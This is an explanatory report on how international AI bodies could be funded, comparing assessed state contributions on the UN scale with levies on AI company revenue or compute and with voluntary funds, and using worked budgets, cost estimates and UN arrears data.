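# Funding international AI institutions through levies on compute, revenue or GDP: design options and legitimacy

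## International AI bodies, what they would cost and how they are paid for now

International AI institutions are organisations through which states, sometimes joined by companies and researchers, study, test or set rules for artificial intelligence, or help poorer countries use it. A few exist, and political leaders have proposed more. People usually compare them with older bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Like those bodies, an AI institution needs money every year for staff and travel. It also needs money for computing power if it tests AI models itself, and for grants if its job is to spread the technology.

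A government or company that supplies a large part of a body's income, and is free to stop, has some influence over it. This is a particular concern in AI because the states and companies with the most to give are largely the ones an oversight body would have to monitor. Much of the debate is therefore about income that no single contributor can cut off. The main candidates are compulsory contributions from states in proportion to national income (usually gross domestic product, or GDP), levies on the revenue or profit of AI developers, and levies on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. A levy is a compulsory charge that a public authority imposes on companies or an activity for a stated purpose.

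Funding for international AI bodies has had less attention than their design. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, complained that proposals for such an organisation often leave out funding, even though some call for total budgets of more than $100 billion.

### Existing and proposed bodies

In August 2025 the United Nations created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss that report and compare their policies. Both bodies deal only with civilian uses of AI, and neither can make binding decisions. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker,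 2026) reports that the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants.

The founding text of both is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). In it, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates". In UN usage, this means that existing staff take on the work without new money, drawing on budgets that member states already fund, partly through contributions tied to national income. The Assembly also encourages states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for instance towards travel for participants from developing countries, and wants those contributions to be public.

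The two bodies therefore rely on borrowed staff and donations. Candidates for the Panel must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, but the General Assembly set no limit on how much a donor may give, and AI companies may give as freely as governments. The Assembly can revisit the arrangement in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to both bodies. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the two bodies, told Stokel-Walker that this review is the only point at which they could get "more teeth", and that any larger UN role depends on persuading the United States, which Oweke called "an extremely uphill task".

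The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN, with its seat in Shanghai. China announced the initiative for it in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, among them Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of that month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. On 9 November the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in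 *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The July signatories add up to 37, so either another country had signed by then or the July count left out China.

WAICO's planned work includes harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. Guo emphasised capacity-building in the Global South, which is more expensive. There is no public information on who will pay for this work. The ministry's summary of the agreement covers WAICO's status, aims and location but not contributions, and the full text does not seem to be available. China seems most likely to pay the early costs, as initiator and host, but this is a guess.

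A third body is so far only a suggestion. In September 2026 a group of national leaders and ministers, with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published. "Frontier" models are those at or near the highest level of capability. The signatories want UN member states to explore an international institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross agreed thresholds of capability. This would be much closer to an inspectorate than anything the UN has now. The signatories do not say who would finance the institution. Their first demand is that companies submit their models to mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, but they do not say whether the companies or the public should pay the evaluators.

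Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries that had signed the Call and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. If only the signatories paid for the new institution, it would start without money from the United States and China, which have the two largest national economies and are home to most of the companies it is meant to verify. Kazakhstan has signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement, so the two groups of signatories overlap.

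The latest push came from the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted it ready within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit encouraged funding but did not require it. Its Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the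 chips on which most AI runs. When asked, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier lab should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. But an institution cannot plan a budget around such payments, because they would compensate for a particular harm after it happened.

### Three kinds of income and two ways of setting a charge

Curl divides the income of international organisations into three kinds. Assessed contributions are sums that member states must pay under an agreed formula. Voluntary contributions are sums that states, companies or foundations choose to give and may stop giving; they are called earmarked when the giver restricts them to a purpose, country or project. Self-generated income comes from the organisation's own activities, mostly fees and sales.

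The mix of assessed contributions, voluntary contributions and earned income varies widely between international bodies. Voluntary contributions supplied 95 percent of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget and more than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's. The International Organization for Standardization earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on technical standards sold by its members. The International Telecommunication Union got 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget from activities such as selling publications and charging for radio filings. Of the three sources, assessed contributions give a body the steadiest income, but governments like them least because they are a recurring expense outside a government's direct control.

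Compulsory contributions are also hard to enforce, because an international organisation cannot collect them by force. It can only withhold something from members that don't pay. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023 over unpaid dues, and the International Telecommunication Union pauses technical assistance to members in arrears. Curl suggests that an AI body could similarly withhold model evaluations, scientific reports or computing resources. That would give it some leverage over a country that depends on those things, but little over one that has its own laboratories. Some members also fall behind because they cannot pay. When Greece could not pay its fees to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, during the debt crisis of 2011, CERN suspended the fees and let Greece remain a member. A body needs reserves to cover the lost income in such cases.

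Curl recommends that an AI body be able to carry out its core functions without any voluntary contributions, because it will sooner or later make a decision that angers a large donor. The UN Panel meets this standard only minimally, because without donations it would still have its borrowed secretariat but probably fewer participants from poor countries.

A levy on AI companies does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. It is compulsory, like an assessed contribution, but the company paying it has no seat or vote as a member. Unlike a fee, it gets the company no particular service in return. For now, it is more useful to distinguish payments by how the amount is set, a distinction that applies to both states and companies.

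Every charge has a base, the quantity on which the payer's share is calculated, such as national income, revenue or compute. An apportioned charge starts from a fixed budget and divides it among the payers by their share of the base. A rate charge takes a fixed percentage of the base, or a fixed amount per unit, and the body receives whatever that yields. Suppose that AI companies with $100 billion of revenue between them are to fund a body that needs $200 million, and that one of them has revenue of $10 billion:

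- Apportioned: $200 million × (10 ÷ 100) = $20 million, and still $20 million next year if every company's revenue doubles.
- Rate: 0.2% × $10 billion = $20 million, but $40 million next year if every company's revenue doubles, when the body's income becomes $400 million.

In symbols, with budget B, rate r and a payer's base b, the apportioned bill is B × b / (sum of all bases) and the rate bill is r × b. The two are identical in the first year but differ once the payers or their bases change. Under an apportioned charge, the body knows its income and the payers bear the uncertainty, since each bill depends on the other payers' bases. If the $10 billion company leaves the scheme, the others must cover its $20 million and their bills rise by a ninth. Under a rate charge, their bills stay the same and the body loses the $20 million. Because AI revenue is growing so fast, a rate that is right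 this year may bring in far more than the body needs in three years, which would be hard to justify to the payers.

The International Maritime Organization bases its members' contributions on the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization bases them on share of trade, so the states with the most at stake pay the most. Curl recommends the same principle for AI. In a joint research laboratory, for example, contributions could follow the number of researchers from each country. Italians make up 16.1 percent of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3 percent, so under that rule Italy would pay more than Germany even though its economy is smaller. Curl admits that members could game such a formula, so he would cap each member's contribution and insist on hiring by merit.

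### What a body would cost

Curl also provides the best available cost estimates. He collected the recent annual budgets of 20 prominent international organisations and sorted them into six groups by function, using a classification by the researchers Maas and Villalobos. He then used the budgets in each group to estimate a cost range for an AI body with the same function.

| Function | Estimated cost a year | Curl's points of comparison and adjustments |
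|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | IPCC, at $10 million; AI reports would have to come out more often and pay their experts |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million | National AI safety institutes already do some of this in a loose network |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | IAEA; there are more actors to watch than in nuclear weapons |
| Managing systemic risk and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Existing bodies such as the World Health Organization would keep part of the work |
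| Joint research | $1–10 billion | The planned US national AI research resource, at $2.6 billion over six years |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | The vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. In most rows the upper figure is ten times the lower, and nobody has yet built a budget from the bottom up by adding up items such as evaluators' salaries and hours of compute. Curl calls the existing budgets imperfect proxies, and his adjustments raise some estimates and lower others. The IPCC is cheap because scientists write its reports unpaid, every five to seven years, and climate experts already describe that arrangement as unsustainable. An AI panel would have to pay people, because its reports could be out of date within months. Sharing the benefits of AI might cost less than sharing vaccines, since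 a subsidised subscription to a good model is cheaper than a cold chain, but the saving would shrink if the fund also had to build internet connections for people without reliable access.

The research row has the weakest basis. To match the private sector, an international laboratory would have to compete for chips and staff with companies that, even in 2024, planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Curl thinks this may be out of reach and that a narrower laboratory is realistic. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in the United States, was then producing cutting-edge research with $30 million a year of computing. Research on the risks of AI could be cheaper still, because it often needs only enough compute to test and adjust models that others have trained.

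National institutes already test frontier models, so their budgets offer a rough check on the rows for coordination and enforcement. Curl gives the British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) a budget of £100 million, or about $132 million, and its American counterpart $10 million. The British institute did everything from setting standards to awarding research grants, while the American one concentrated on evaluating models. The broader British programme falls within the range of $50–500 million, and the narrower American one falls well below it. This is only weak support for the range, because Curl does not say what period the £100 million covers and both figures date from 2024. Models that work for a day or more on their own are slower and more expensive to test than the chatbots of that year, so the old budgets are more likely to understate present costs than to overstate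 them.

The UN Panel looks underfunded compared with the estimates in the table. It does the work described in the first row, which is estimated to cost $5–50 million a year, but its founders gave it no new money.

Curl also argues that money is often not the obstacle. On standards enforcement, he doubts that a government would submit to an international inspectorate while it can write the rules and restrict exports with a few friendly countries. The supply chain for advanced chips runs mainly through the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which have little reason to hand over the control this gives them. If he is right, a generous levy would not be enough to create a working inspectorate, though it would still determine who could threaten the inspectorate's budget once it existed.

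### The Global Fund for AI

The most fully developed plan for funding an international AI body, the proposed Global Fund for AI, relies wholly on voluntary funding. The fund would give grants to countries that have almost no capacity to use or build AI. A UN advisory body recommended such a fund in September 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide", and *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025), a report by the UN Secretary-General to the General Assembly, sets out the details.

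In the Global Digital Compact, member states asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" and stressed investment from the private sector and philanthropy, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. This request put compulsory levies outside the scope of A/79/966, so their absence is not evidence that the UN considered and rejected them.

The case for the fund starts from a classification of countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" countries at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. Countries in the lowest tiers have unreliable connectivity, little compute, few specialists and often no plan. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the share was 84 percent. Private investors stay away because the returns are too low for the risk. The fund would help these countries reach a minimum level of skills, compute, data and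 models, adopt a national strategy and connect to international work. Development banks and investors might then take an interest. The Secretary-General acknowledges that other funding has been offered, including a $60 billion fund announced at an African summit in 2025. However, several of these announcements did not include clear sources of funding. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

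The initial commitment would be $1–3 billion, enough to move a first group of countries up a tier over two to four years. Spread evenly, that is between $250 million a year (the smaller sum over four years) and $1.5 billion a year (the larger sum over two). Governments and philanthropies would provide the core. The report adds several less usual sources, the most interesting of which is a "digital infrastructure transaction contribution", in which a consortium of large technology platforms would donate a tiny percentage, for example 0.01–0.05%, of the value of their "relevant technology transactions".

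This is a percentage charge that platforms would pay voluntarily. To raise $1 billion a year, the participating platforms would need $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate (0.01%) or $2 trillion at the higher (0.05%). The Secretary-General neither defines which transactions are relevant nor estimates their volume, and says only that the digital economy is massive. A platform handling $500 billion of transactions a year would contribute $50–250 million. The report describes sums on this scale as virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders. That may be true as a percentage, but a finance director whose competitors had stayed out of the consortium would notice a $250 million payment.

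The precedents in the report are also less voluntary than the proposal. One is the universal service funds to which telecommunications companies contribute in many countries. The other is the charge on airline tickets that helps to finance Unitaid, a global health agency, and has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006. The Secretary-General acknowledges the difference, calling the AI version "donation-based rather than taxation-based". The ticket charge has raised an average of about $130 million a year over 19 years, roughly an eighth of what the fund would need in order to spend $1 billion annually.

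Bonds are the other main device. The model is the International Finance Facility for Immunization. Donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, which the World Bank turns into bonds. The money from investors goes at once to Gavi for vaccination, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. But bonds only bring money forward. They depend on binding pledges, so they are no use to a fund whose donors want to keep the right to stop paying. Much the same is true of loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants. Forgiving a poor country's debt in return for its own spending on AI would be a real transfer, but it would come from creditor governments, which would have to agree to it case by case.

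An administrative agent would run the fund under a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and other stakeholders, including representatives of recipient countries. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and a separate advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society give advice "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". Among donors, only the large ones would therefore help make operational decisions. Contributions and decisions should be public, though financial reporting would show only the fund's overall spending.

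Voluntary funding needs no treaty or tax law. The fund is also meant to close once it has met its goals, so it has less need of a permanent income than an inspectorate does, and a grant programme can shrink in a bad year without losing its purpose. However, the countries at tier 0 have no other source of support. The Secretary-General wants grants to be predictable enough for them to plan long term, but the fund's grants can be only as predictable as its donors' commitments.

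The fund does not appear to have raised any money so far. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Guterres set a target of $3 billion and called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", as quoted in UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. That is true only of the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. In July, a year after A/79/966, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that recommendations for the fund would come soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries had offered help in kind by nominating centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building. allAfrica's report on the Bridgetown summit in late November still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". The UN's own news reports from the three occasions mention no pledges or payments. Guterres leaves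 office at the end of December.

### Two reference budgets

Levy rates on GDP, revenue or compute are hard to judge without knowing how much money they must raise, so the worked examples in the following sections all use the same two budgets. One is $200 million a year for an oversight body, which sets standards, tests frontier models and verifies that developers comply. The other is $1 billion a year for a capacity-building fund, which helps poorer countries use and develop AI.

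The $200 million is within Curl's range of $50–500 million for enforcing standards. It is also about one and a half times the British institute's figure for 2024, which seems a reasonable allowance for a body that would have to work in several countries and languages and satisfy governments that do not trust one another. The $1 billion is the bottom of Curl's range for sharing benefits. It is consistent with the pace of spending implied by A/79/966, and it matches Guterres's $3 billion if the fund spent that over three years. Neither sum is a forecast. Anyone who thinks testing will cost $400 million can double the results, because an apportioned bill and the rate needed to raise the budget are both proportional to the budget.

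The larger sum is five times the smaller, but the two bodies also differ in what they could earn. A capacity-building fund has nothing to sell to the countries it serves, whereas an oversight body could charge for audits. Curl estimates that about 45 companies have the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products rest, and that auditing them at roughly $200,000 each would raise some $10 million a year, provided that member states passed laws requiring them to submit. That is a twentieth of the reference budget. To cover all of it, each company would have to pay about $4.4 million a year, twice the $2.2 million that listed companies in the United States spend on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting. The largest developers could easily afford that, but the smallest of the 45 perhaps could not. At 22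 times the estimated price of an audit, the charge would be a levy rather than a fee for a service, with a flat rate that ignores company size.

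## Contributions from states in proportion to national income

Since 1946 the United Nations has divided its regular budget among its members according to what each can afford. Its formula, the scale of assessments, sets the percentage each member pays of the budget approved by the General Assembly. A new scale takes effect every three years, and the present one runs from 2025 to 2027. The scale is the natural starting point for an AI body because governments know it and other treaty bodies copy it instead of negotiating their own.

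### How the UN calculates a member's share

The calculation starts from gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), UN statisticians convert each country's GNI into dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and average it over several years. They do the whole calculation twice, for 2020–2022 and for 2017–2022, and take the mean of the results. This is a compromise between members who wanted a long period, which smooths out shocks, and members who wanted a short one, which is closer to present circumstances. A bill for 2027 is still based on incomes from five to ten years earlier, so it does not reflect any growth in a country's income from AI since 2022.

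The first adjustment is for foreign debt. Each year the statisticians deduct 12.5 percent of the external debt of any country below the World Bank's high-income line from its national income, on the assumption that the country repays over eight years, though repayment actually takes about nine and a half. The adjustment shifts less than one percentage point of total contributions between countries. Some members of the committee would abolish it because most of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, including some that lend large sums abroad.

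The discount for low income per person matters far more. Its threshold is the world average, which was $11,897 in the three-year calculation and $11,473 in the six-year one. A country below the threshold has its share cut by

0.8 × (1 − y / T)

where y is its income per person after the debt adjustment and T is the threshold. India's income per person is about 18 percent of the threshold, so the cut is 0.8 × 0.82, or roughly 66 percent, and its share falls from 3.1 percent to 1.1. Countries above the threshold cover the cost. The United States is exempt from this, because it is about to reach a ceiling, and any points it took on would go straight back to the other members, poor ones included.

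Three limits complete the calculation, and the United Nations resolution that adopted the present scale kept all three. No member pays less than 0.001 percent. No country on the UN's list of least developed countries pays more than 0.01 percent, which saves Bangladesh a lot because it has 0.46 percent of world income. No member pays more than 22 percent, which now reduces only the United States' share. This ceiling is a political decision. It was 39.89 percent in 1946, and the Assembly lowered it in stages to 25 percent in 1974 and 22 percent in 2001.

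| Share of the total, in percent | World income | After debt | After low-income discount | After floor and least-developed ceiling | After 22% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 4.576 | 5.416 | 5.431 | 5.692 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Ireland | 0.375 | 0.380 | 0.449 | 0.450 | 0.472 |
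| Kenya | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The discount can produce sudden jumps in assessments. Between the last two scales, China's share of world income rose by 10.6 percent, but its assessment rose by 31.1 percent, from 15.3 to 20.0 percent of the budget. This was partly because China crossed the threshold in the three-year calculation, where it lost its discount and began helping to pay for other states' discounts.

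Committee members also disagree about which countries should get the discount. Some object that 106 of the 133 countries receiving it are middle-income. If the threshold were the World Bank's line for low-income countries, $1,053 per person, the discount would shift 0.1 percentage points between countries instead of 8.5, and India's share would nearly triple. Others reply that a threshold set at the world average reflects economic reality, and that countries lose the discount as they grow richer.

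### Why national income and not GDP

GDP counts everything produced inside a country's borders, including profits that belong to foreign owners. GNI leaves those profits out and adds what residents earn elsewhere. This makes GNI a better measure of capacity to pay, which is what the UN wants to measure. A UN working group agreed in 1995 that gross national disposable income would be better still, because it also counts transfers such as the money that migrants send home. The obstacle is a lack of data, as only 65 members had supplied that figure for 2022 by June 2024.

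For most countries, GDP and GNI differ by a few percent, but Ireland's GDP has in recent years been roughly a third larger than its GNI because American technology and drug companies book large profits there. On the UN's present scale, which is based on GNI, Ireland would pay $0.94 million towards the $200 million oversight body and $4.7 million towards the $1 billion capacity-building fund. If the UN used GDP instead, those contributions would rise to about $1.3 million and $6.3 million.

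GNI is not obviously fairer to other states in this case. The Irish government collects a good deal of corporation tax on profits that GNI assigns to foreigners, so it can afford to contribute more than Ireland's GNI suggests. When GNI assigns a Californian company's profits to the United States, the American bill does not rise, because the ceiling already holds it at 22 percent. A body that expected AI companies to move profits between countries would have to consider this, because some of the income would not count towards any state's contribution.

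### The two reference budgets on the UN scale

The next table gives the bills in millions of dollars, first for the oversight body and then for the capacity-building fund. In the second column, the United States has not joined. In the third, it has, and every member pays its share as calculated just before the 22 percent ceiling is applied.

| | Present scale | United States absent | Before the 22% ceiling |
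|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.0 / 220 | – | 50.6 / 253 |
| China | 40.0 / 200 | 44.0 / 220 | 38.7 / 194 |
| Germany | 11.4 / 56.9 | 15.3 / 76.6 | 10.9 / 54.3 |
| India | 2.2 / 11.1 | 3.0 / 14.9 | 2.1 / 10.6 |
| Kenya | 0.07 / 0.37 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.35 |

None of these sums is large for a government. World income over the six-year period averaged about $91 trillion a year, so even the $1 billion fund would cost around $11 for every $1 million of income. A member at the floor would pay $2,000 a year towards the oversight body.

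The column without the United States follows the precedent of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), which the United States never ratified. The convention scales up the final UN percentages so that its own members' shares total 100 percent, while keeping both the 22 percent ceiling and the limit for the least developed countries. Afghanistan, for example, pays 0.007 percent on this scale instead of 0.005 percent on the UN scale.

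If this method were applied to an AI body without the United States, simple rescaling would raise China's share to 25.6 percent, but the ceiling would hold it at 22. China's bill for the oversight body would therefore rise by only $4 million, or a tenth. Germany's would rise by almost the same amount, but that is an increase of a third. Without the ceiling, China would pay $51.3 million and Germany $14.6 million. The founders would thus have to choose between placing a heavier burden on middle-sized members and relying on China for a quarter of the body's income.

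The third column understates what the United States would pay on a scale that never had a ceiling, because the country would then have to help fund the low-income discount. Spreading the discount over every country above the threshold raises each one's share by 13.6 percent in the six-year calculation, and would raise it by nearer 9 percent in the three-year calculation, where China also contributes. On these figures the American share would be about 28 percent, or $56 million for the oversight body and $280 million for the fund. Germany's bill for the oversight body would fall to about $10 million.

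The ceiling costs Germany about $1 million a year, while an American absence would cost it $4 million. A government in Germany's position has good reason to accept the ceiling if it persuades the United States to join.

### Other ways to divide the bill

CERN also charges its members by national income, using a three-year average of net national income, which deducts the wear and tear on buildings and machines. Germany pays about a fifth of the total. CERN can do without the UN's elaborate discounts largely because its members are fairly similar in wealth, which the members of a global AI body would not be.

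The World Trade Organization sets its members' contributions by their share of world trade. Using that formula for the oversight body would roughly halve the United States' bill, to some $22 million, because the country has a quarter of world income but only around a ninth of world trade. Germany and other countries that trade heavily for their size would pay more. Trade in goods and services has little to do with how much a country gains or risks from AI, so the main advantage of the formula would be less dependence on the United States.

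Each government chooses the contribution it owes to the International Telecommunication Union from a list of classes that runs from a sixteenth of a unit to 40 units or more. This avoids disputes over formulas and lets governments with a strong interest in telecommunications pay more. But every government has a reason to choose a low class and let others make up the difference. The system would suit an AI body that needed to start quickly, provided that a few rich countries wanted the body enough to set an example by choosing high contributions.

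The IAEA is the closest parallel to an AI inspectorate. For decades, members paid for the ordinary operations in its regular budget on a scale derived from the UN's. They paid for safeguards, the inspections that check whether nuclear material has gone into weapons, on a separate scale that shielded poorer members from most of the cost. Richer members covered the difference. The reasoning was that countries without nuclear industries should not have to pay much for inspecting those that had them. The agency began to phase out this arrangement in the early 2000s.

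Copying shielding would cost the other members little. The roughly 130 countries that get the UN's low-income discount in both calculations together pay about a tenth of the budget, which would be $20 million for the oversight body. If they paid nothing and the 22 percent ceiling stayed, Germany's bill would rise from $11.4 million to about $13 million. The drawback is more political than financial, since rich members might then treat the inspectorate as their own.

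### Charging members for what they gain

Curl expects governments to accept compulsory contributions more readily if each member's payment rises with how much it benefits from the organisation. This principle is workable for a joint laboratory, because researchers and papers can be attributed to countries.

Oversight is harder to divide in this way. Its main benefit is assurance that nobody is training or releasing a dangerous model unnoticed, and every country gets that assurance whether it pays or not. No statistic measures how much it is worth to Kenya or to Germany. Inspectors would focus most on the countries with the largest AI companies, whose governments may well see inspection as a burden. There may be good reasons to charge those governments more, but the benefit they receive is not an obvious one.

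A benefit key could also undermine the inspectorate, which depends on honest declarations. If contributions were based on the number of frontier models each country declares, or the number of sites it opens to inspectors, a government could cut its bill by declaring fewer models or opening fewer sites. A key based on national income does not create this incentive, because no country will shrink its economy to save a few million dollars.

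Charging states according to how much they benefit works better if the body can withhold the benefit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules for frontier AI. A supporting agreement on chips would bar states without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips. Access to those chips can be measured and priced, so members could pay according to how many they imported or how much computing power they had installed. But the charge would fall on countries that buy chips, not on those that design and make them. If contributions depended only on imports, the United States might pay one of the smaller amounts for its size, although it would have the most influence over the scheme.

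The principle that beneficiaries should pay fails completely for the capacity-building fund, because the countries that benefit most cannot pay. National income is a better basis for both reference budgets. Curl's argument still works for particular services, such as an evaluation that one government requests for its own purposes, where the body can identify the beneficiary and bill it.

### When states do not pay

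Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach the amount of its contributions for the previous two full years. The Assembly can let a member keep its vote if circumstances beyond its control prevent it from paying. In June 2024 Afghanistan and Venezuela had no vote. Afghanistan owed $901,259 and could have regained its vote by paying $227,905, but it had paid nothing since the Taliban took power in 2021. The Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia were also far enough behind to lose their votes, as they had been for more than 30 years, but the Assembly had exempted them.

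Curl wants an AI body to combine penalties for missed payments with the kind of leniency CERN showed Greece, which would otherwise have had to pay with money from its own research institutes. The UN offers leniency through multi-year payment plans, which are voluntary and have a mixed record. Somalia paid more than its plan required in 2023 and 2024, but São Tomé and Príncipe never completed the plan it submitted in 2002.

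These countries owe very little. The United States, by contrast, can pay but has decided not to. It owed $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, of which $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which draws on a paper by the Congressional Research Service.

Part of the US peacekeeping debt builds up automatically, because the UN charges the United States 26.15 percent of peacekeeping costs but Congress capped payments at 25 percent in 1994. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* puts the current annual peacekeeping budget at $5.1 billion, so the gap adds about $59 million of debt a year even when the United States pays the full amount its law allows. Congress could also cap contributions to an AI body, whatever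 formula the treaty contained.

The threat of losing its vote had some effect on the United States. In August, when the administration began to transfer $725 million, experts warned that it would have to pay more to keep its vote in January, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. The money arrived in September, together with $102 million for peacekeeping. UN spokesman Farhan Haq then said that the United States was no longer at risk under Article 19 in 2027, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported. The timing suggests that the sanction sets a minimum payment. A large member can keep its vote by paying enough to stay below the arrears limit while still owing billions, whereas Afghanistan lost its vote over less than $1 million.

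An AI inspectorate would have even weaker penalties for non-payment than the UN has. It could suspend the vote of a state in arrears, but it could not sensibly stop inspecting that state's laboratories, since that would harm everyone else.

A government can also leave, as the Trump administration is doing by withdrawing the United States from more than 30 UN bodies. A departing member normally still owes its old debts but doesn't have to pay for later years, so the remaining members must divide its share among themselves or cut the budget.

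### The UN's cash shortage

At the end of September 2025, 57 member states owed the UN $1.87 billion for its regular budget, of which the United States owed $1.5 billion, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*. The UN had collected only 66.2 percent of that year's assessments, the research institute IISD reported, and had already borrowed all of its Working Capital Fund, the reserve for such gaps. In December Guterres told the Assembly's budget committee that cash would remain fragile "regardless of the final budget approved", as quoted in Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025).

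That proved correct. The Assembly cut the 2026 budget by 7 percent from the year before, to $3.45 billion, but a smaller budget does not help if the largest members still pay late. By 30 April 2026 unpaid assessments had reached about $2.8 billion, and the UN had enough cash to last until mid-August, according to a United Nations (2026) account of the committee's debate. In early July China also still owed about $430 million of its $635 million for the year, as The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reported, and only 119 of the 193 members had paid.

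An old accounting rule made matters worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference to its members, even when it had underspent because members had not paid. For example, if it budgeted $100 but collected and spent only $80, it had to cut the next year's bills by $20, money it had never received. On 30 June the Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, during which the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Without the change, it would have had to credit members $420 million in January 2027, about 13 percent of the 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the reform to keeping a damaged boat afloat until it reaches the coast. An AI body could avoid the problem by stating in its financial rules from the start that it will return unspent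 money only if it has the cash.

By 1 October 2026, 143 members had paid in full, according to the United Nations (2026) list of contributions, though only 55 had met the 8 February deadline. Later in October, an Indian diplomat, Surendra Adhana, told the budget committee that unpaid regular assessments had fallen to $1.46 billion and that one member owed over 90 percent of them (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026). Guterres has proposed a $3.3 billion budget for 2027, while warning that efficiency savings will not end the cash shortage (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026).

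### How stable assessed contributions are

Curl and others recommend assessed contributions for their stability, but the UN's record only partly supports this. If one member owes over 90 percent of the $1.46 billion outstanding, the other 192 together owe less than $146 million, or about 4 percent of a year's budget. Nearly every government pays in the end, including many that are poor or hostile to one another. Unpaid assessments also remain debts, whereas a voluntary donor that lost interest would owe nothing. The United States has just paid $827 million to the UN, even though its president regularly criticises the organisation.

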